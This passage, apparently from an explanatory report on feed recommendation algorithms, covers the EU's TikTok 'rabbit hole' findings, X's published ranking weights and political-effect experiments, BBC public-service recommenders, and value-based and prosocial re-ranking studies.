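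The November finding concerns how TikTok infers interest from behaviour. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a notice dated 6 November, says the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if it is about sadness, isolation or body image. If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as what the Commission's press release calls "positive signs of interest" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole". Critics of YouTube used the same phrase for a drift towards more extreme videos, but the Commission is mainly worried about repetition.

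Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One example was the "what I eat in a day" genre, where watching one video may do no harm but watching hundreds could. Removing posts can't solve this problem, because it comes from repetition rather than any individual post.

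TikTok accepts much of this in its own 2025 risk assessment. According to Isola, TikTok says there that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. Its main response is "dispersion", which means avoiding a run of similar videos on sensitive themes, but it doesn't say in the assessment how much repetition it allows. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it removes. Isola points out that we can't use those figures to judge whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that stay up.

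The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. Martin reports that it believes refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "Not Interested" stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues' results partly support this. In their tests, the button worked well while accounts kept using it, but in a third of the runs the topic returned once the accounts started watching videos about it again.

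### More weight for what people say

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as watch time. It also wants regular testing of the algorithm and controls that are easier to find, according to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie.

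It isn't obvious which signals would count as explicit. Auditors usually count likes, but the Commission includes them among the behaviours TikTok misreads. The German group reasonably points out that people sometimes like or share a video because they think others should see it. A button that meant "show me more of this" would be clearer. Even then, a person with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for more dieting videos, so the change would help most where people's stated preferences differ from what they watch.

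There might be enough data to try such a feed. Even the donors with the least personalised feeds liked about 30 of their first 1,000 videos on average. But people who agree to donate their data may use the app more actively than others, and the feed would have little data on someone who never presses anything.

The findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators, according to IT-Online. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The German group estimates the maximum fine at roughly €10 billion, based on ByteDance's revenue.

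TikTok denies the accusations. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the company called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". In February it had told Stokel-Walker, for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), that the findings on addictive design were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

### Does repetition harm mental health?

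The audits give good evidence that the feed repeats topics, but it is much harder to show that the repetition makes people ill. As with the study of people at risk of eating disorders mentioned earlier, the feed may be responding to feelings people already had. Some people may also find comfort in hearing from others who feel the same way.

Kaplan and colleagues cite research linking fitness and dieting videos to worse body image. This supports the Commission's concern about the videos' subject matter, but its case also depends on repetition. To test the effect of repetition directly, researchers would have to compare the health of people who had seen many similar videos in a row with that of people who had seen fewer, or had seen them spread out.

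Martin reports that the Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Such experts can judge which videos are likely to be harmful when watched in large numbers, but analysing videos doesn't measure their effects on viewers. Officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results. For the February finding, the Commission also relied on published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction.

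Internal documents suggest that TikTok knew about some of the risks. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that the company's own research supported many concerns about children's safety. One document, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), said compulsive use interfered with sleep, school and time with loved ones. TikTok replied that the reporting used misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. The documents are useful evidence of what staff believed, but staff can mistake a correlation for a cause.

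TikTok has already run a suitable experiment, though for a different purpose. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) describes a confidential company report from 2023. TikTok had switched off its safeguard against repetitive, potentially harmful videos for a random 10% of American users, or about 15 million people, including children. According to the report, this allowed the company to measure the effect on daily active users and "core metrics". With a random group that large, the company could have surveyed people about their mood or sleep and detected even small differences. The experiment's results aren't public.

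One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of TikTok placing him in the group. According to details from the company's review, included in a letter to TikTok from two senators (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), he had viewed 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day, and 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles. Nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules, so his case involved more than the lawful videos at issue in Europe. His case shows how concentrated a feed can become without the safeguard, but many things contribute to a suicide, so we can't tell from it whether he would have lived with a different feed. TikTok said its "hearts break" for any family that suffers such a loss, and that it invests heavily in safety.

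These gaps matter less in law than in science. Articles 34 and 35 concern risks, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made a particular person ill. TikTok could breach its duties by not properly assessing a plausible danger that it acknowledges in its own report. But the evidence does matter for the remedy, because if repetition causes little of the harm, a feed based on stated preferences might be more pleasant to use without improving anyone's health.

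### Who runs the American feed

The Commission's decision would apply in the EU. In the United States, TikTok USDS Joint Venture has controlled the feed since a deal in January 2026 brought in American investors. Its chief executive is Adam Presser, while Shou Zi Chew remains chief executive of TikTok Inc. The senators wrote to both men.

Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, told Stokel-Walker that the American version was already "almost a complete fork" and that its logic would probably become significantly different. Isola was less sure that the European app would end up different from the rest, partly because American states have also sued TikTok over addictive design. If the versions do separate, researchers will have to audit each one, because results from one may not hold for another.

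## X: a published ranking algorithm and two independent experiments

Twitter, which changed its name to X in July 2023, is the only major social network to have published much of the code behind its feed. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and released parts of the code on 31 March 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he hoped volunteers would improve the code and expected its release to settle whether Twitter was "shadow banning" people, meaning secretly showing their posts to fewer users. That year, two groups of academics tested the feed without the company's help.

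### The 2023 formula

Twitter's main ranking model predicted about ten behaviours for each post and combined them in a weighted sum. The weights were in a text file that came with the code. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, which is 27 times as much. The largest positive weight, 75, was for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. A repost counted for 1. Opening the conversation under a post and staying there for two minutes counted for 10, and reporting the post counted for −369.

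Suppose Joan's two candidate posts are again a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's complaint about cyclists. This example uses invented probabilities and leaves out the other behaviours.

| Predicted behaviour | Weight | Photograph: chance | Photograph: points | Complaint: chance | Complaint: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
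| Reply | 13.5 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| Report | −369 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.369 |
| Score | | | 1.13 | | 1.40 |

The complaint ranks first because Joan is more likely to argue with it. Nearly all the points for both posts come from replies, and the tone of a reply makes no difference, as with comments in Facebook's formula. Reports count heavily against a post, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that Joan will report the complaint lowers its score by about a fifth.

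The Knight First Amendment Institute approved of two features of the formula. It gave no weight to pausing over a post while scrolling, a signal that would have promoted things people can't help staring at. It also gave a high weight to negative feedback such as "not interested", so users could improve their feeds by spending some time rejecting posts.

Many readers of the code were more interested in its labels for authors. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes some of these labels, including "author_is_elon", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_democrat". They don't show that Twitter raised or lowered anyone's score, though they look damning, because engineers could also use them to check whether a change had affected one party more than the other.

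### What changed in 2026

X published a new version of its code on 20 January 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the feed now used a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. X said it had removed every hand-made feature, the facts about posts and users that engineers had chosen as inputs to the old model. The new model instead learns which parts of a user's history matter. This probably makes the feed better at predicting behaviour, but outsiders can learn less from the code because the ranking depends more on what the model has learned.

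Musk promised updates every four weeks. The next major one came on 15 May and, according to Bessi, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, let people run the whole process on their own computers with a small demonstration model. On 13 August, X added the working weights for the ranking score, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. These are some of them, as listed by Social Media Today:

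| Predicted behaviour | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, explains that these weights reflect how common each action is, as well as how pleased or displeased the user was. A rare action needs a large weight to affect the score, which would explain why a block counts for less than pressing "not interested". The article also corrects a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, so the formula doesn't count the reports a post has already received.

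The model now makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how many seconds the viewer will spend on it. Each predicted second adds 0.004 points, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with 100% probability. X then multiplies the total by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and for reposts and replies from accounts the viewer does follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. X also lifts the occasional post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to give new people some chance of finding an audience.

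When two people follow each other, X also adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. Counting only likes, reposts, replies and reports, the photograph in the example would score 0.21 without this bonus, behind the complaint at 0.31, or 0.23 after the discount for strangers. With the bonus, the photograph scores 0.51 and ranks first. X has gone back to something like Facebook's 2018 idea that a conversation between friends is worth more than one between strangers.

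The August code also has separate rules for whether X may show a post at all, and they are stricter for strangers than for followers. Following an author removes 26 checks. One of the filters for strangers is set to catch as much spam as possible, even though it makes more mistakes that way. A harmless post could therefore disappear from recommendations while the author's followers still see it, which might feel to the author a lot like a shadow ban. At least one rule comes from Brazilian law rather than X's own priorities. It limits recommendations of some posts around Brazil's 2026 elections, and a comment in the code quotes the law.

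### Publishing code and checking a feed

"Weights" has two meanings here, which makes the releases sound more complete than they are. The ranking weights are a short list of numbers that set how much a reply counts. The model's own weights are the huge set of numbers it learned in training, which it uses to estimate how likely Joan is to reply. X has published the ranking weights for the current feed, but not the live values of the model's own weights. In 2023, NYU CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, noted that Twitter had left out the model weights, key parameters and the data. The 2026 releases also leave out the training data, the advert auction and the instructions for some of the AI systems that assess posts.

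Someone with only the formula can explain why replies matter, but can't work out why a particular post reached Joan or which political views the model predicts will draw replies. Researchers made a similar complaint about the January release in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published, which limits the code's use as evidence about past events. Amnesty International (2025) assessed the public algorithm a year after the racist riots in Britain in the summer of 2024, when false claims about the attacker's religion and background had spread on X. Such an assessment can identify risks in the design but can't reconstruct what the live system showed people at the time.

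In July 2026, Musk said that X would open its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to confirm that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) noted that the company's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The August release included one tool that works on live data. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, describes a settings page where people who post regularly can download a file showing any labels X has applied to their account or posts. The file gives these users some evidence about shadow banning, though it still comes from X.

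### Asking people about every post

Researchers can test a feed without its code by collecting what it shows. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter's first code release, and reported the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the engagement-based feed would have shown them. The researchers also obtained the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. Many people took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

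Participants then saw the posts mixed together in random order. For each one, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. If a post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about either side.

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
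|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The standard deviation here measures how much chronological feeds vary from person to person. If that variation follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means a typical engagement-based feed is angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Among political posts, the difference in authors' anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The team tested 26 outcomes, and the significant results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The team also had GPT-4, a language model, label the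 posts, and its labels showed differences in the same direction as the readers' answers.

Users liked the engagement-based feed very slightly more overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. A company looking only at usage could conclude that people preferred everything about it, including its political posts. Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes this gap between engagement and stated preferences. The survey answers aren't necessarily right, though, since people may give researchers more respectable answers than they would act on.

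### A feed rebuilt from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed for each user. They gave a post 1 point if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them. They then took the ten highest-scoring posts from the roughly twenty they had collected, breaking ties at random.

Posts in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the engagement-based feed. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side. It was also less hostile, mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

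The Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues had suggested the opposite for race and religion, where people's quick reactions favoured their own group more than their considered preferences did. Milli and colleagues think favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. That seems plausible, because many people would defend avoiding the other party's posts, but few would say the same about posts by people of another race.

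The pool held only twenty posts, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if there had been more of them. The researchers got better results when they broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side. Hostility fell a lot, and people didn't get a more one-sided feed. This method uses stated preferences first, but someone, in this case the researchers, still has to decide that less hostility is better.

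The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they had to consider each post instead of scrolling past it. The audit measured their immediate reactions, which may not last. The algorithm had also already influenced the chronological feeds used for comparison, because people often follow accounts they first saw in the engagement-based feed.

### Switching the algorithm on

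Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested lasting effects in an experiment published in *Nature* as *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned them to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people.

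Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The experiment could therefore test both switching the algorithm on for some of the chronological users and switching it off for some of the algorithmic users. The Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020 had tested only switching it off.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
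|---|---|---|
| Using X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share of policy priorities that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. The 4.7-point effect is a rise from about 38% to about 43% in the share of people's priorities made up of issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Several of these results would be only moderately convincing alone, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers therefore combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index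 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and a shift that large would arise by chance 0.4% of the time.

The half of the study that found no effect from switching the algorithm off had 3,759 people, while the half that did find effects had 1,206, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect.

Neither change detectably affected which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with life. The null result on dislike need not conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that algorithmic posts made people feel worse about the other side, because a post can annoy someone briefly without changing how they feel about the other party weeks later. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and dislike are too firmly set to shift in seven weeks, whereas opinions on a current court case are easier to change. However,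 dislike of the other party did change when other researchers re-ranked hostile posts on X.

### Why switching it off changed so little

The researchers used another browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that hundreds of participants would have seen in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33% and 32%. The algorithm therefore increased the share of conservative posts proportionally more than the share of liberal posts.

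The change in who wrote the posts was bigger. News organisations wrote 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from about 22% to 27%. This may be partly because the chronological feed favours accounts that post very often, as news organisations do. It is also consistent with a goal of maximising predicted engagement, because a person can learn something from a headline without pressing anything.

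The main explanation for the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is that people follow accounts it shows them. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, the researchers checked what each participant would see in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had been on the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. Suppose Ravi spends seven weeks on the algorithmic feed and follows three activists he finds there. If he then switches to the chronological feed, their posts still appear, at the top whenever they are the most recent.

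People who had used the algorithmic feed for years would have made most of these choices long before the study. Switching it off brought them more news but didn't significantly change the share of conservative posts they saw. Earlier choices like these could also explain why turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no measurable effect on attitudes.

This account is convincing but is based on fewer people than the main result. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. The rise of 3.7 points in following conservative accounts represents about ten people. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also somewhat older, better educated and keener on news than the rest. Adjusting for this didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in traits the researchers hadn't measured,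 such as a wish to control one's own feed.

The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The researchers also had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. All were active users in the United States, and the experiment took place in a single summer, when X still used the older ranking system. The results are strong evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions, but the size and direction of the change could be different now.

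### The goal, the users or the owner

A feed can lean to the right without its owner's politics causing it, though Musk's politics could have added to the lean on X. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study of Twitter's algorithmic feed, introduced in 2016, which found that it already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. Their own experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024.

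Optimising for engagement could produce the rightward lean if right-wing posts attract more reactions. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, an expert argues that they do, because populist and right-wing politicians use emotion, insults and disinformation that quickly provoke both agreement and outrage. On this view, Musk wouldn't need to tell programmers to favour the right, since the model would learn to do so from users' behaviour. This is an informed argument about how the system could work rather than a test of the live model.

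*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) partly supports it. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected both feeds from 715 American users and compared the values in the posts with the values each user had reported in a questionnaire. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

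Replies seemed to be the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but often replied to things that didn't. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from the rest. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. A Democrat who keeps arguing with conservative posts may therefore get more of them, even if neither the user nor the owner wants that. But the study was observational, and Epstein said it couldn't show whether Democrats argue more or X has more right-wing posts to argue with.

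X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely accepted this diagnosis. Bier wrote on X that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that in July 2026 the company had given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 points to a weight of 5, which makes it four times as large, not fifteen. Bier gave no data for the claimed reduction. If it is even roughly right, this one weight strongly affected how much anger people saw, and X's staff could have changed it years earlier.

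This makes it hard to separate the system's goal from its owner's choices. "Engagement" could mean replies from anyone, replies from friends or copied links, and each would favour different posts. Whoever runs the company chooses which to use and whether to keep a formula after learning what it promotes. Twitter's 2023 formula may have favoured confrontation by accident, but the company chose to keep it after the audit's results were public.

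There is also some evidence of more direct influence. In February 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Musk had created a special system to show users his own posts first, which he denied. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X* (2024), Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic looked for a later change in the months around that year's presidential election. They found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238% from around the day he endorsed Donald Trump.

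That jump could mean that X began promoting Musk's posts, but the endorsement was also major news and came on the day someone tried to assassinate Trump. If X had only shown the posts to more people, reposts should have risen about as much as views. Instead, reposts per view rose by about 40%, which suggests that readers had also become more interested, or that X was showing the posts to more sympathetic readers.

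A better test would give the live model the same post under different authors' names and compare the scores for the same viewers. Researchers could then see whether the model favours Musk or one party when the words are identical. They could also change the ranking weights and see how much of the political lean disappears. Both tests require the model's current learned weights and realistic user histories, which X has not published.

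## Feeds ranked by stated values: the BBC and the re-ranking experiments

X could make friends' conversations count for more by changing one number. In principle, a company could go further and rank by something other than engagement, while keeping all its predictions. The BBC's legal duties push it towards this. Researchers have also tried it on commercial feeds, using browser extensions that re-order posts before people see them.

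### How the BBC applies its values

Under its Royal Charter, the BBC must serve all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive output to "inform, educate and entertain". It must also support learning and reflect the whole of the United Kingdom. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022) contrasts these duties with the aims of private media companies, which mainly seek revenue and market share, so they use recommendations to increase engagement and time spent.

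A recommender system can't maximise "distinctive" or "impartial" until someone turns them into numbers. Variety is easier to measure. *A Quantum Machine Learning Approach to Content-Based Media Recommendation* (2026) describes a test with the BBC's own recommender software and 10,000 users. Following earlier BBC work, it scores recommendations for both accuracy and diversity. One diversity measure is based on the genres within each person's list. Another, coverage, is usually the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to anybody.

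In a simple version of the first measure, a list's score is the share of pairs of programmes that belong to different genres. If Joan's list has three crime dramas and a gardening programme, three of its six pairs mix genres, so it scores 0.5. If Ravi's list has four comedies, it scores 0. This measure would detect narrowness in one person's list, which a concentration index for Netflix's whole audience would miss, but it doesn't take into account how good the programmes are.

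The BBC relies on people for the rest. In 2023, its data scientists compared algorithms on past data, then chose one together with editors and product managers. To test a prototype, editors compiled a list of awkward items, such as political stories and distressing subjects. They rated the prototype's recommendations in an internal tool and added comments. The data scientists adjusted the algorithm, or wrote rules that blocked or demoted certain items, until the ratings reached a threshold. The system then had to stay above a quality threshold for a set number of weeks before the public could use it.

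The team also tried to correct one personalised recommender for popularity, using a method called inverse propensity scoring. It gives a view more weight when the user was less likely to come across the programme. If people are ten times as likely to come across a quiz show as a poetry documentary, one view of the documentary counts as much as ten views of the quiz show.

Once a recommender was live, however, the BBC judged it by its click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click on. Its staff considered this a very rough measure of public value and were looking for better ones, including whether people came back. The BBC therefore used editorial values to decide which recommenders could launch, but if two algorithms both satisfied the editors, the one with more clicks would probably be preferred.

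The BBC has an advantage over social media companies here, because it makes or commissions everything it recommends. Its editors can also choose a set of programmes and let the algorithm decide only the order in which each person sees them. But the BBC has to serve everyone in the country, whereas a commercial service can concentrate on people who are easy to please. The BBC's product managers said they had no good solution to this. Staff from different professions also found it hard to agree on terms, and they had no way to tell users how the system had chosen their recommendations.

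These problems persist. *The personalisation dilemma in public service media* (2025) still lists metrics for public service values as a research gap. It comes from the Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures, which the BBC hosts but which doesn't speak for the BBC. The paper cites a report that found personalised recommendations on British public broadcasters' streaming services were making arts, religion and international programmes less prominent. Recommendations based on clicks would tend to have this effect if fewer people choose such programmes. In *Public service streaming platforms should promote public service content. Why don't they?*, Bolton (2025) thought regulators and policymakers had not kept up with how broadcasters use their streaming services.

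Other public broadcasters have gone further by putting a value into the ranking itself. Germany's ZDF includes measures of diversity and novelty in its streaming recommendations. In the Netherlands, NPO asks thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender system, according to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025). YouTube also collects stated opinions through surveys, but it asks whether a video satisfied the viewer. Joan might enjoy a programme that she thinks has little public value, or be bored by one that she thinks ought to exist.

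### Nineteen values and a slider for each

The BBC's editors can review a sample of programmes, but no staff could read every post on X. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore used GPT-4o, a language model, to review posts, and let users choose which values to see more or less of.

They took their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory treats values as broad goals that guide people in many situations. The current version arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-transcendence, the group that includes caring, tolerance and protecting nature, is opposite self-enhancement, which includes achievement, power and wealth. Conservation, which here means keeping things stable, includes security, tradition and obeying rules. It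 is opposite openness to change, which includes independent thought, novelty and pleasure. Someone can care about both tradition and novelty, but acting on one often makes it harder to act on the other.

GPT-4o read each post, including any pictures and links, and scored it from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gave each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The ranking score is again a weighted sum, but with values in place of predicted behaviours:

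*score* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₉*v*₁₉

Here *v* is how strongly the post expresses a value and *w* is the user's weight for it. Posts with the same score stay in the order X gave them.

Suppose Joan wants more caring and somewhat less achievement in her feed, so she sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5. Ravi sets caring to 0.25 and achievement to 1. Both leave the other 17 values at zero. The posts and their labels are invented.

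| Post | Caring | Achievement | Joan's score | Ravi's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour thanks people for meals after an operation | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 |
| A coach celebrates a pupil's first win | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| A stranger complains about cyclists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A friend announces a race result | 0 | 6 | −3 | 6 |

Joan sees the neighbour post first. She also sees the complaint before her friend's race result, which she may not have intended. Her weights only affect caring and achievement, and the complaint expresses neither. Ravi's top two posts are tied, so they appear in X's order.

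The scale also gives 0 both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that contradict it. A recipe and an intolerant rant would both score 0 on tolerance, so if Joan turned up that slider, it would raise tolerant posts but would not rank the rant below the recipe.

The results also depended on X's preference inference, because the posts came from each user's For You feed, where X had already chosen them for predicted engagement. The new ranking then picked twenty from a pool of roughly 200 to 270. A user who wanted to see posts about nature could get them only if X had put some in the pool.

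GPT-4o's labels were about as good as a person's. The researchers compared them with human labels for 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual rater's differed from the average of the others by 1.07 points. GPT-4o did worse than individual raters on three values (novelty, pleasure and achievement), but by no more than 0.21 points. An error of about one point could easily change the position of a post that scores 1, though it may not matter much for one that scores 6.

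### Could people tell the difference?

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire on their personal values. The researchers then showed each person two unlabelled feeds side by side and repeated this four times in total. One feed was in X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value the person had rated highly. The person had to say which feed had more of that value.

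People chose correctly 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. About 37% got all four right, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. Some values were much easier to spot than others. People chose correctly 89.7% of the time for caring, 62% for independent action, and 47.1% for avoiding upsetting other people, which is no better than chance.

In a second experiment, 250 people controlled the sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 61.5% of the time. Recognition didn't clearly fall further as people changed more sliders. With several weights, posts can rank highly for different reasons, so it is harder to tell how the feed is ranked.

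Participants disagreed about how many sliders they wanted. Some who were limited to five complained that they had to leave out values they cared about, while some who had all 19 felt overwhelmed.

Among the 47 people who could move every slider, settings tended to match questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. The value-based order had almost nothing to do with X's. The average rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones) was 0.06, which means they agreed on which of two posts should be higher only about 53% of the time.

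Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone can't establish that, since sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a figure near zero. The correlation does show that the sliders produced a very different feed. The researchers say it would take a longer study to learn whether people would prefer that feed or still be using it a month later.

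They also argue that optimising for engagement favours individualistic values, such as pleasure and novelty, over social ones. For evidence, they added up the labels in people's engagement-based feeds, giving more weight to posts near the top. A label of 6 counts as 6 if the post is first in the feed and about 1.4 if it is twentieth. By this measure, values with a personal focus averaged 4.14 and those with a social focus 1.55. Pleasure scored highest at 8.86, followed by novelty at 7.13.

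These figures describe what was in the feeds but don't show whether ranking caused it. People may post more about fun than about justice, in which case a chronological feed would lean the same way. Isolating the effect of ranking would require comparing the same users' ranked and unranked feeds. The two highest-scoring values are also two of the three on which GPT-4o did worse than individual human raters.

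When people set their own weights, self-transcendence rose by 4.47 points and self-enhancement by only 1.27. But openness to change, the group that includes pleasure and novelty, rose by 3.83. These users wanted more posts about other people's welfare, but they don't seem to have rejected entertainment.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues tested whether re-ranking a feed changes affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own political side and how they feel about the other. For ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, a browser extension re-ordered the X feeds of 1,256 people. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension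 moved them down for some participants and up for others.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reduction in polarisation was equivalent to 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect when they switched X's whole algorithm on or off for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, while Piccardi's team moved only the posts most likely to make people dislike each other. Their result is also more convincing because moving the posts in opposite directions changed people's feelings in opposite directions.

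That experiment lasted only ten days and covered a single platform, which may be unusual. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran longer and more widely, on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Its organisers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, had a panel of academics judge the entries, and tested three of them along with two algorithms they had chosen themselves.

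The extension sent the text of the posts to the researchers' server, which could re-order them, remove some or add others. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged. Everyone had the same half-second delay, so no group's feed felt slower than another's. In the results below, a negative number means less polarisation.

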